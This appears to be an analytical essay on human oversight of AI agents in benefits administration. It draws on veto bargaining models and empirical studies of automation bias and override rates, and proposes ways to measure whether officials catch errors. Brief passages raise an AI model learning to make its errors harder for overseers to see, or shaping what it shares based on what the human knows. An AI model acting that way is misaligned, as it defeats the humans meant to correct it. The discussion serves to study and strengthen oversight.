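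Suppose a housing officer thinks £400 is the right award and considers an overpayment as bad as an underpayment of the same size. If the tenant gets nothing when she refuses a proposed award, refusing leaves the outcome £400 off, so she prefers any award between £0 and £800 to refusing. If the tenant would instead get £350, perhaps because last year's award continues, refusing leaves the outcome only £50 off, so she accepts only awards between £350 and £450. Her formal power is the same in both cases, but she would approve an award of £150 only if refusing it left the tenant with nothing.

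Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal's *The twilight of the setter?* offers evidence from Oregon school budget votes that fallbacks matter this much. Until 1987, a district whose voters rejected its proposed budget often fell back to zero or very low spending. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed at least the previous year's spending in cash terms, which sharply limited districts' ability to use the fallback as a threat to win approval for relatively large budgets.

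Applying the argument to AI agents is again an interpretation. Romer and Rosenthal's setter pushes for the biggest budget, and a housing agent has no such goal. If the office configured it to keep spending down, however, it might similarly propose awards only just better than nothing. A bad fallback does damage even without that pressure, because it leads officers to approve the agent's mistakes. It also matters who sets the fallback. Romer and Rosenthal assume that the setter does not control it, whereas the staff who configure a benefits agent may also decide what happens to a claim after a refusal.

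In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), an AI agent bargained for a simulated user and then asked the user to approve a deal that left them with $57 out of $100. The user consented, reasoning that $57 was better than the $0 they would get without a deal. The user's earlier authorisation of that price was also a reason to consent, but when the agent asked for approval, the only alternative was no deal.

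If the officer can enter the £400 award herself, she no longer has to choose between a bad proposal and a bad fallback. A screen with only "approve" and "reject" buttons therefore gives her much less control than one with a box for the correct amount, provided she has the time and knowledge to work it out.

### Three officers and one definition

Three officers in the housing office, Joan, Derek and Moira, each review 100 claims a day.

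Joan's agent never makes a mistake, and she never overrides it. Whether her override is effective depends on whether she would notice and correct an error if the agent made one. A manager could find out by putting a false rent figure into a few test claims. Without such a test, her record looks the same as that of a colleague who approves everything unread, so a low override rate alone is weak evidence of whether an override is effective.

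Derek rejects one claim in ten at random. If his agent gets 5 claims in 100 wrong, he stops on average one wrong award every two days, along with 19 correct ones. He changes many outcomes, but never because they are wrong, so his override is not effective. He would do better to pick ten claims a day at random and read them properly.

Moira used to reject every award that arrived without the page of the tenancy agreement showing the rent. The staff who configure the agent noticed and changed its instructions so that it always attaches the page. Her veto has improved every claim she sees, even though she has not rejected an award for months.

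Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2020), in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, explain how an unused veto can have such influence. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the proposer knows what the other side will accept. In theirs, he does not know which outcome the vetoer likes best. He wants an outcome of 1, and a veto leaves the outcome at 0. He can offer her a menu of options instead of a single proposal. If a veto is likely enough, his best menu contains everything from 0 to 1, and she often gets exactly what she wants without vetoing anything. If he thinks she probably agrees with him, he offers her less choice because he is less worried about a veto.

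The influence therefore comes from the proposer's fear of refusal. An officer known for approving everything will have little influence, even if she has the same formal power as Moira.

Moira's case also shows that a person can influence an agent's work without having an effective override. Suppose she stops reading the attached page. The agent will keep attaching it because nobody has changed the instructions, so her earlier refusals will still shape the claims. But if the agent misreads the rent, she will no longer notice the error, so she will have no effective override for that claim.

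### When an agent would anticipate a veto

A human subordinate learns what his superior will reject because he remembers the last refusal, dislikes redoing work, and can ask what was wrong. Baum and colleagues point out that people who delegate to other people rely on professional training, shared knowledge of the organisation and conversation to convey their broader aims. None of these is reliably available with an AI agent. If a supervisor rejects a claim and nobody records the reason where the agent can use it, the next claim will have the same fault.

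*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) tested whether language models that know about a veto take it into account. In each of 60 games, Qwen3-Next-80B played three representatives, each instructed to get the most points for its own group. One of them made a single final offer, and unless all three voted for it, everyone received a fallback. Before the offer, the representative who stood to lose from the proposer's favourite plan could ask for a different one, and it always asked for a plan that would benefit all three groups.

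In one game, the fallback was worth 41 points to the proposer and 42 to each of the others. The second representative asked for a plan that paid 51, 58 and 60. The proposer offered 77, 33 and 71 instead, the second representative voted no, and everyone got the fallback. The proposer could have chosen another plan that paid its own group 57 and still left the others better off.

Each of the 60 games ran twice with the same payoffs and the same reminder that the offer needed three yes votes. In one of the two runs, the proposer also saw a count of how many groups would gain from each plan. The representative who would have lost points vetoed 83 of the 120 offers. The other 37 benefited everyone, and all of them passed. With the reminder alone, only 6 games ended in a deal that benefited everyone, although picking one of the four plans at random would have put such a deal to the vote half the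 time. With the counts as well, 31 games did. As Ali notes, the proposer may just have learned to pick a plan marked "three", without working out how anyone would vote.

The games involved one model, a short list of plans and known payoffs, so they cannot show how stronger models, or an agent in a benefits office, would behave. They do show that telling a model about a veto may not be enough to make it plan for one. The vetoes protected the second representative from a loss but could not get it the better deal, because only the proposer could put a plan to the vote. Similarly, an officer who can only reject an award can block a bad one but cannot propose a better one.

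Offices and their suppliers can make an agent's proposals reflect past refusals in several ways. The office can write its officers' standards into the instructions, or give the agent access to earlier refusals and the reasons for them. The supplier can train the model on officers' decisions. Or, as in Moira's case, the staff can watch for refusals and change the instructions themselves, so that people rather than the agent anticipate what officers will refuse.

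Training on approvals has its own risk, because a model can raise its approval rate either by making better proposals or by making errors harder to see. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) raises a related concern about systems much more strategic than those benefit offices use. Drawing on Aghion and Tirole, it suggests that an agent's behaviour may depend on what the agent predicts the human knows as well as on how often the human has intervened, and that this could affect which information the agent shares. The paper calls this line of work speculative. But even a system with no strategy can learn habits that get awards past a hurried officer, such as writing a confident summary that leaves out a conflicting document. If an office trains its agent on approvals, a fall in rejections could mean that the awards have improved or that officers have become less able to spot the bad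 ones.

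## Why officials with a veto defer

An officer in the housing benefit office approves an award based on a rent of £560, although the rent in the tenancy agreement is £650. She had time to check the figure and could have corrected it on her screen. The office's log records only that she approved the award, and there are four possible explanations for why she did.

One reason is automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output even when other available information shows it to be wrong. The officer saw £650 in the agreement, or could easily have looked, but assumed that the agent reads figures better than she does. Another is selective adherence, which means following a system's advice only when it fits what one already believes. If she thinks tenants on a certain estate exaggerate their rents, £560 will have seemed about right. Or she may have known the figure was wrong but feared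 blame, because she would have had to explain a correction to her manager but not an approval. Finally, her trust may have been reasonable. If the agent misreads one rent in 500, she was probably right to spend her time on other parts of the claim, even though the agent misread this rent.

The remedy depends on why an official defers. Showing an officer the tenancy agreement, for example, won't help if she already knows that the rent is wrong. An office could use a few tests to find out which explanation applies.

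| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Show officers a wrong figure and the evidence against it. Tell some that the figure came from the agent and others that it came from a colleague | Officers accept the figure more often when they think it came from the agent |
| Selective adherence | Change the tenant's name or address and nothing else | Officers accept the same award for some tenants and question it for others |
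| Fear of blame | Ask officers in confidence whether each award is right, and compare their answers with what they did | Officers approve awards that they privately think are wrong |
| Reasonable trust | Let the agent's accuracy fall on one type of test claim, and tell officers how it is doing | Officers check that type of claim more closely |

### Experiments with scores and predictions

Psychologists first documented automation bias in fields such as aviation and health care. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2021) tested whether it also occurs in government, using three experiments in the Netherlands in 2020 and 2021. Participants played members of a school board who had to let one of three new teachers go. They saw a short written evaluation of each teacher and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted her future performance, supposedly with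 95% accuracy. Some participants read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and the rest read that consultants had produced them. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to choose between relying on the scores and relying on the evaluations.

Most participants went against the score. In the first two experiments, with 1,509 participants from the general public, 11.1% let the lowest-scoring teacher go when the score came from an algorithm and 10.5% when it came from consultants. Chance could easily explain a difference that small. Among the 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment, the figures were 4.8% for the algorithm and 8.6% for the consultants, the opposite of what automation bias would produce.

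To test selective adherence, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc gave the lowest-scoring teacher a Moroccan surname, El Amrani, in half the cases. Among 792 members of the public of Dutch descent, 12.3% followed the low score when she had that name and 8.6% when she had a Dutch one. This difference is fairly weak evidence, because it is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction. The bias was no stronger for scores from algorithms than for scores from consultants. Among civil servants of Dutch descent the pattern reversed: 5.0% followed the score for El Amrani and 8.3% for a teacher with a Dutch name.

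The civil servants took part in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk, and had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. A third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal when the survey asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made the civil servants wary of both algorithms and discrimination. That is plausible, but they had no comparison group from before the scandal.

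These experiments also put the contrary evidence in the same small table as the score, which made it unusually easy to find, but the housing officer has to open the tenancy agreement to discover that the agent is wrong. People who sensibly weigh a warning in front of them may still fail to look for one, which is also a form of automation bias.

In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen studied 124 Dutch police officers in 2021. The officers read up to three scenarios, about a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing, and chose one of two places to intercept the suspects. A mock AI system recommended either the place that experienced officers would expect, such as the one near the motorway after a cash machine robbery, or the other one. Across 294 responses, officers trusted the expected recommendations more. When the system gave no explanation, trust averaged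 5.26 on a seven-point scale for expected recommendations and 4.73 for unexpected ones. Each extra point of trust raised the odds that an officer followed the advice by just over a quarter.

Selten and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but some of it may be good judgement. Knowing how robbers usually escape is relevant to deciding where to wait for them, whereas a teacher's surname is irrelevant to how well she teaches. The scenarios had no correct answer, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the officers who ignored the system were right.

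### Overseeing a system that discriminates

In 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the largest of these experiments, with 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. As Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 528 members of the public first did timed sums and played a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. The professionals then chose whom to "hire" or "lend to" from 12 pairs of these people, and their pay depended on how well one of their choices had performed.

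About a third of the professionals chose without help. Another third had a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told both AI groups which kind of system they had, and warned the generic group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The two AI groups were equally likely to follow the advice.

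Neither group followed the system very often. Even when its recommendation clearly favoured one applicant, the professionals chose that person only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the system. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the problem was algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes algorithm aversion as preferring human judgement even when the evidence shows that the algorithm is more accurate.

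The discriminatory advice still changed who got chosen. Professionals without AI favoured women, those with the fair system showed no gender bias, and those with the generic system favoured men. An overseer can therefore reject a lot of advice and still pass on the system's bias. EU Policy Lab (2025), summarising the study for the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

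Gaudeul and colleagues also say that the professionals followed the generic system more when it shared their preferences, which would be selective adherence. Their analysis gives this little support, because the professionals' stated preferences for men or women, or for Germans or Italians, affected their choices about as much without AI as with it.

### Experiments with language models

These older experiments used scores and simple predictions. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 experiment that tested chatbot advice on 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. The caseworkers help people apply for SNAP but do not decide claims. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the programme's rules. Thirty-one worked alone, and the other 94 saw a suggested answer to every question. The researchers wrote the suggestions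 in advance, so they could set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53% to 100%.

Caseworkers without suggestions got 49% of the questions right, and those with suggestions averaged 70%. But wrong suggestions lowered accuracy sharply, especially on easy questions. Caseworkers without suggestions got 75% of these right, compared with about 30% for those shown a wrong suggestion. Only four easy questions appeared with a wrong suggestion, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. Many caseworkers must have given up an answer they would have found by themselves. This looks like automation bias, although the experiment did not test whether a colleague's wrong suggestion would have misled them just as often.

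Trusting the chatbot was also reasonable in a way. Even the worst version was right 53% of the time, so a caseworker who always agreed with it would have done slightly better than the average caseworker working alone. But the caseworkers could not adjust their trust to match the chatbot's accuracy. They said they followed about 70% of its suggestions, and this share did not vary significantly with its quality. Their estimates of its accuracy barely correlated with its actual accuracy (0.04). They also rejected good advice, getting only 65% of the hard questions right even when every suggestion was correct.

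*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at Colorado's labour department in which eight unemployment adjudicators worked on 200 old claims, with a language model in some weeks and without it in others. The model drafted follow-up questions for the claimant or employer, and the adjudicators could edit, delete or add to them. All eight said editing the drafts was important. The time spent editing on complicated claims cancelled out the time the model saved, and reviewers who did not know which questionnaires had involved the model saw no overall improvement in quality.

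The Colorado adjudicators seem much less deferential than the caseworkers in Los Angeles, but their situation was easier. They had no backlog to clear, and they were revising questions rather than judging whether an answer was right. Managers had also helped choose the participants. The drafts contained no planted errors, so the trial does not show how many the adjudicators would have caught.

Officials may also have good reasons for wanting to hand over work. König and Weißmüller (2025) asked 300 German civil servants to choose between hypothetical ways of delegating the counselling of citizens to AI. The civil servants cared most about how well the AI would serve clients, and less about efficiency or what others expected of them. Their answers suggest that some deference comes from concern for the public, but we can't tell from them how closely these officials would check the AI's work.

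No AI agent handled a case from start to finish in any of these studies. An officer has more to check with the housing office's agent than with a single suggestion, because the agent takes 12 actions and a mistake in one can affect all the later ones.

### Blame and the moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In the same way, the person who takes the blame protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots suddenly had to fly the plane by hand. In the housing office, the officer whose name is on the notice could be blamed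 for the £560 rent even if other staff had designed a screen that hid the tenancy agreement.

Whether the prospect of blame makes an officer override more or less depends on which mistake she expects to answer for. Let *p* be the probability, in her view, that the agent's award is wrong. Let *A* be the blame she expects if she approves a wrong award, and *R* the blame she expects if she changes a right one. If she cares only about avoiding blame, she will override when

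*pA* > (1 − *p*)*R*, which is the same as *p* > *R*/(*A* + *R*).

If an official expects equal blame for wrongly changing an award and wrongly approving one, she overrides the agent whenever she thinks the award is more likely wrong than right. If a wrong change would bring three times as much blame, she has to be more than 75% sure that the award is wrong. If a wrong approval would bring three times as much, the threshold falls to 25%.

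*A* may be small in an ordinary week, because a tenant who gets £90 too little may never find out. The manager, however, can see every override. After a scandal, *A* is much larger. This fits the Dutch civil servants in 2021, who followed the algorithm less often than human experts. But they may instead have learned that algorithms can be wrong, and none of the experiments described here varied the blame that participants would face.

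The Joint Research Centre's follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals give some idea of how such pressure feels. The interviewees saw their role as representing their employer's point of view and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. This would lower *R*, because an officer could point to a rule when her manager questioned an override.

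People may also feel less responsible when a machine is involved. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc discuss an older theory that automation acts as a "moral buffer" because the person feels that the system is in charge. An officer could then take less care over an award and still get the blame if it is wrong.

### How watching erodes skill and attention

Pilots who mostly monitor an autopilot get little practice at flying by hand. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the general problem in *Ironies of Automation* in 1983. The more a system does, the more its operators lose the skills and situational awareness they need to take over, which leaves them least prepared for the rare emergencies the system cannot handle.

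Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that when people oversee AI agents, "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents produce plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so overseers start to rely on shortcuts. They get less practice at gathering and questioning evidence, and become worse at both. New staff may never learn to do the work.

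Mitchell and colleagues' paper reviews existing research and makes an argument, but it contains no new measurements. Some of the research they cite did measure or observe something close to what they describe. In one study, experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. In another, people who wrote essays with a language model had weaker brain connectivity, which Mitchell and colleagues call initial evidence. They also cite programmers' own accounts of how hard it is to keep paying attention. This evidence makes a decline among benefits officers plausible, but it does not show how large the decline would be or how soon it would begin.

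Keeping track of a plan while an agent carries it out is much harder than judging a page of search results. Sceptics reply that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, but Mitchell and colleagues answer that an agent's user is expected to authorise actions rather than judge a page.

Lost attention and lost skill are different problems for the housing office. An officer who loses focus late in the afternoon may recover by the next morning, but rest will not restore her skill if she has not assessed a late claim herself for two years. She might then be right to trust the agent's judgement over her own, but the tenant would have lost the protection of an officer who could tell when the agent was wrong.

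### What researchers have tried

Explaining a system's recommendations is a popular remedy, but the results are poor. In the Dutch police experiment, some recommendations came with a short reason, for example that robbers often flee by motorway. The reasons had no significant effect on officers' trust, though Selten and colleagues accept that a larger sample might have revealed a small one. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) compared text, visual and combined explanations of a system that predicts crime. The combined version made retired police officers trust the system more but did not improve their decisions. A language model's explanations may also misstate what drove its actions, as Mitchell and colleagues point out.

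Warnings have not worked much better. The professionals who knew their AI could lead them to discriminate followed it as readily as the others followed a fair AI. Gosciak and colleagues add that a warning can reduce trust in correct suggestions.

More evidence supports showing how uncertain the system is. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites earlier studies in which this helped people recognise unreliable advice and made them less likely to follow it. Gosciak and colleagues caution that confidence scores may not improve accuracy when people and models tend to make the same mistakes. They are now testing whether quotations from the policy rules help caseworkers. A quotation lets a caseworker check the answer only if she reads it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users took the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy.

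Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that overseers record their own judgement before they see the agent's. This should stop the agent's answer from becoming the starting point for their thinking. Recording a judgement first takes time, and the paper notes early evidence that people may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. It could also encourage selective adherence, since an officer who has already committed to an answer may accept only advice that agrees with it. And it works only if the officer's own judgement is good, whereas the caseworkers in Los Angeles would have started from an answer that was wrong about half the time.

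The case for training is still mostly theoretical. Mitchell and colleagues suggest regular practice without AI, lessons in how AI outputs go wrong, and planted errors to show when an overseer has stopped noticing them, but they don't test these measures. Experience alone does not seem to be enough, since years in the job were only weakly related to how well the Los Angeles caseworkers did. The housing office could combine several of these ideas by having each officer assess five claims a day before seeing the agent's answer. This would keep the officers in practice and show the office how often their independent judgement differs from the agent's.

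*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites earlier research in which having to answer to other people for a decision reduced automation bias. But requiring officers to explain only their overrides discourages them from overriding. If the office instead asks for reasons on a random sample of all decisions, an officer also has to be ready to explain why she accepted a rent of £560.

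## What recorded override rates show

Most case-handling software logs what officials do, so an agency can usually count how often they change or reject a system's output. Override rates from job centres, child protection and bail courts range from a reported figure below 1% to more than half. These rates are for risk scores or fixed scoring rules, not AI agents, so we can't infer from them how often benefits officers will overrule an agent. They do show how easy it is to misread an override rate.

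### Job centres, child protection and bail courts

In 2014, Poland's job centres began sorting unemployed people into three profiles. A counsellor interviewed each person, software calculated a score from the answers, and the resulting profile determined what help the person could apply for. Accounts of the scheme often say that counsellors changed fewer than 1% of profiles. This figure is second-hand and rough, but a low rate would not be surprising because, according to HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet, the rules made it difficult to change someone's category.

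Counsellors could also influence the result less visibly. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* explains that some interview questions were open-ended, and the counsellor had to match each reply to a standard answer. The question about a person's main obstacle to returning to work had 22 possible answers. A counsellor who thought someone needed more help could have picked a different one, and this would not have shown up in a count of changed profiles. The ministry advised counsellors to hide the questionnaire and its answer options from the unemployed to guard against abuse, so jobseekers could not easily spot a wrong choice. Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights group that gathered statistics from 100 labour offices, called for a right to appeal against the profile.

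Since August 2016, child protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used a score from 1 to 20 to help decide which reports of possible neglect to investigate. When the score for a child's predicted risk of ending up in foster care is 18 or higher, the screen labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and staff need a supervisor's approval not to investigate it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found that staff investigated 66% of these cases up to December 2017, an override rate of 34%.

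That override rate depends on which cases are counted, because a technical fault made some cases display the wrong score. Staff left 29% of the cases that should have carried the label uninvestigated, whether or not the label appeared. Before the county had the tool, they left 42% of such cases uninvestigated, which means they were already investigating 58%. The tool raised this to 71%, so most of their agreement with it was probably not deference.

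*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 cases decided by 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm gave each defendant points for factors such as earlier convictions and recommended release or detention before trial. The judges departed from its recommendation in 18% of cases overall, but they rejected 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. A benefits office that publishes a single override rate for awards and refusals could hide a similar gap.

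A judge who often overrides an algorithm may still be influenced by it. In the same city, the release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation switched from release to detention. Kentucky offers a cleaner test, because its judges already saw risk scores before the state added explicit recommendations in June 2011. The state added them only for cases below a certain score. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found that a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that the recommendations reduced judges' liability for mistakes. An override log would record agreement both when the recommendation had changed the judge's decision and when the judge would have been lenient anyway.

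Angelova and colleagues cite several other studies in which judges frequently overrode algorithms, including Stevenson and Doleac's study of sentencing in Virginia. Judges may pursue several aims at once when sentencing, so a Virginia judge who ignored a risk score may have accepted its prediction but given more weight to something else. Even a very high override rate there would therefore not mean that judges considered the algorithm wrong.

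### Why the same rate can mean opposite things

Let *p* be the share of a system's decisions that are wrong, *d* the share of those errors that officials catch, and *f* the share of sound decisions that they wrongly overturn. The override rate is then

*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*.

An agency that knows only its override rate has one equation with three unknowns. Suppose officers in the fictional housing benefit office override the decisions on 4 of the day's 400 claims, a rate of 1%. The table shows three situations that would produce this rate. It assumes that officers correct every error they catch, and that whenever they overturn a sound decision, the new one is wrong.

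| | Agent's errors | Errors caught | Sound decisions overturned | Wrong decisions sent out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good agent, officers catch half the errors | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Poor agent, officers catch 5% of the errors | 80 | 4 | 0 | 76 |
| Good agent, officers catch nothing and make mistakes of their own | 8 | 0 | 4 | 12 |

A manager who sees only the 1% override rate can't tell whether 4 tenants or 76 are getting the wrong decision. A higher rate wouldn't be reassuring either, because officers might be correcting more errors or overturning more correct decisions.

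Overrides reduce the number of wrong decisions only if officers correct more decisions than they spoil, that is, if *pd* is larger than (1 − *p*)*f*. If the agent makes 80 errors a day and officers catch half of them, wrongly overturning 40 of the 320 sound decisions, or 12.5%, would cancel the benefit. If the agent makes only 8 errors and officers catch half, the limit is 4 of 392, or about 1%. Officers therefore have to be much more careful about overruling an accurate agent than a less accurate one. This calculation treats all mistakes as equal, but an office might reasonably accept several small overpayments to prevent one wrongful refusal.

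### Whether overrides make decisions better

The bail study is the strongest evidence against letting frontline decision-makers override a system. A judge who releases more people will usually see more of them miss court, even if she chooses well, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

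They had to estimate part of the answer, since nobody can observe how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. The researchers could therefore look at judges who released nearly everyone with a given score, and use how those defendants behaved to estimate how defendants with the same score who were detained by stricter judges would have behaved.

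Under the judges' decisions, the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again was 2.4 percentage points (15%) higher than it would have been under the algorithm. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges underperformed it and the other 10% outperformed it. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had picked their overrides at random.

The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a court administrator could not have used override rates to tell them apart. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The worse judges, for example, gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, they ranked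 demographic factors such as race as more important than the better judges did, and mental health, drug use and money as less important.

The law in that city told judges to consider only missed court dates and new arrests, and the results were similar for different kinds of misconduct and different groups of defendants. Both facts make it less likely that the judges were pursuing some other goal. Angelova and colleagues also cite a hiring study with a similar result, in which managers who often overrode a test ended up with worse hires.

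In Allegheny County, however, staff did resist faulty scores. The fault sometimes made the database return a zero for families who had a history with the county, so the tool displayed too low a score. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher than the one displayed, compared with around 30% of the others. They also seem to have chosen the right families to investigate. After visiting, investigators opened a case for more than half of the families with understated scores and only 15% of the others. The investigators could not see the score, so it could not have influenced them directly.

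Staff were less good at spotting scores that were too high. They overrode the "mandatory" label in 43% of the cases where it appeared by mistake, meaning that the corrected score would not have triggered it. They overrode 34% of all cases with the label, so the rate for correct labels must have been below 34%. Staff could tell wrong labels from correct ones to some extent, but they still followed 57% of the wrong ones. Some of those families may have needed a visit anyway.

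The direction of an error also mattered in a Maryland sentencing study cited in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. Human errors had produced incorrect sentencing recommendations. Judges tended to discount those that were too harsh, but were more likely to go along with ones that were too lenient for violent offences.

Several things could explain why the Allegheny staff look so much better than the bail judges. The most important is probably the kind of error they faced. When the tool treated a family's history as blank, staff could open the record and see that it wasn't. The bail algorithm's mistakes were failed predictions, and no document can show on the day of the decision whether a defendant will come to court. The bail judges also had less information. They usually decided from a short report before the hearing, and the hearing generally lasted less than five minutes. Allegheny staff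 had the details of the call and the county's files. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* adds that these staff had learned to do the job before the score existed.

The two studies also measured different things. The Allegheny study looked at whether staff noticed faulty scores, and the bail study looked at whether judges did better than a score that worked properly. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) tried to make the second comparison for Allegheny in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. In their original analysis, the algorithm alone would have been right for 51.0% of children, against 46.5% for staff using it. After the county sent them corrected data, the figures were 48.4% for the algorithm and 50.4% for the staff, and they no longer draw any clear conclusion about which is more accurate. So the Allegheny staff may have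 been good at catching faulty scores but no better than the bail judges at improving on a score that works.

The agent's misreading of the rent resembles the Allegheny fault, because the officer can check the rent against the tenancy agreement. A prediction that a claim is probably fraudulent is closer to the bail cases. The housing office therefore has more reason to trust an override when the officer can point to a document than when she has only a feeling about the tenant. This is an inference from two quite different settings, and neither study varied only the kind of error.

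There is also good evidence that people and a score can do better together than either would alone. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681 at another American child protection agency. Teams of about five workers decided which families to investigate. For a random selection of families, they could look up a score from 1 to 20, and they did so in at least 73% of those decisions. Children in this group had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than the control group, although the agency did not investigate more families overall. Hospital records are a better test than foster care placements, which partly depend on whom the agency decides to investigate.

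This trial has no meaningful override rate because the tool gave a score but no recommendation. The teams did not simply investigate more high-scoring families. Their notes suggest that the score helped them focus on information it did not cover, such as recent changes in a family's circumstances. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the tool also did better than the algorithm would have done alone. This estimate comes from a simulation, since the agency could not legally or practically let the algorithm decide without the teams.

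Research on racial disparities in Allegheny fits this pattern. Stapleton and colleagues calculate that if the county had investigated every high-scoring case and no others, the investigation rate would have been 17.9 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. With staff making the decisions, the gap was 7.1 points. In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) compared staff decisions before and after the tool was introduced, using referrals from 2010 to 2019. The gap had been about 11 points, and the tool reduced it by 3.3 points. By their measure, unnecessary investigations and missed cases both became less common for Black and white children. Two of the three researchers helped develop the tool, but their findings are compatible with those of Stapleton's team, which did not help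 develop it.

### Measurements that would tell an office more

Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes that US agencies monitor the people who review AI recommendations. Agencies would audit a random sample of the reviewers' responses, look for officials who approve cases faster than anyone could read them, and track each official's override rate. For the highest-stakes decisions, officials would have to give written reasons. Agencies would also keep a file on each AI system recording, among other things, whether its human reviewers "empirically use their discretion".

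Caputo would treat an official who never overrides the system, or seems to do so at random, as evidence that oversight is not meaningful. Joan, whose agent never makes a mistake, would fail this test however carefully she read. Random overrides are also harder to recognise than the proposal implies. Most of the bail judges did no better than chance, yet their overrides followed clear patterns, such as harsher treatment of people from out of state, so an auditor who looked only for a lack of pattern would have missed these judges.

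Review times are more useful, although they can only prove that an officer did not read something, not that she did. If she needs at least 40 seconds to find and read the rent clause in a tenancy agreement, an approval after 10 seconds proves that she did not read it. She may not have read it in four minutes either, since she could have been on the phone. The office could also log whether she opened the agreement at all. But once officers know that their manager watches these figures, some will open the document and wait.

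Comparisons between officials are fairest when the office assigns claims at random, so that everyone gets a similar mix. If one officer then overrides 4% of claims and her colleagues 1%, the difference probably comes from the officers, not the claims. The office still has to check a sample of her overrides to see whether she is catching more errors or making more. It should also be cautious about ranking its staff, because even with an average of about 610 cases per judge, the estimates in the bail study were generally too imprecise to identify which individual judges were good. Greater consistency doesn't prove that decisions have improved either. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that Allegheny's staff differed less from one another in their racial disparities after they began using the tool, but this could also happen if they all deferred to the same score.

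Mistakes discovered later are not representative of all mistakes. A defendant can miss court only if a judge has released him, so missed court dates can reveal mistaken releases but not mistaken detentions. Similarly, a later check against tax records may expose an overpaid benefit, but a tenant who was wrongly refused may give up, leaving the mistake undiscovered. If the housing office judges overrides by the mistakes it discovers, officers who turn refusals into awards will look worse than officers who do the reverse, even if both are wrong equally often.

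Planting errors is the most direct way to measure how many of them officials catch. The fault in Allegheny did this by accident. The researchers who studied it note that running it as a deliberate trial would have been unethical because real children were involved. A housing office can avoid most of the risk by putting false rent figures into copies of old claims, or by ensuring that no test claim can produce a notice or a payment. Officers should know that tests take place, but not which claims are tests.

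The result applies only to the kinds of error the office plants. Officers who reliably spot a misread rent may still fail to notice that the agent ignored a letter from a hospital. The office should plant errors at several of the agent's 12 steps, such as the earnings query, not just in the final amount. It shouldn't plant too many, because finding them often may make officers more alert than usual. Small tests give only rough estimates. If officers catch 10 of 40 planted errors, the best estimate of *d* is 25%, but the true figure could plausibly be from 14% to 40%.

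The office can estimate how often the agent is wrong by having a second officer work out claims from the original documents, without seeing the agent's answers or what her colleague did with them. If her result differs, a third person finds out who was right. Teams in the control group of the child protection trial did something similar on a large scale by deciding without the score.

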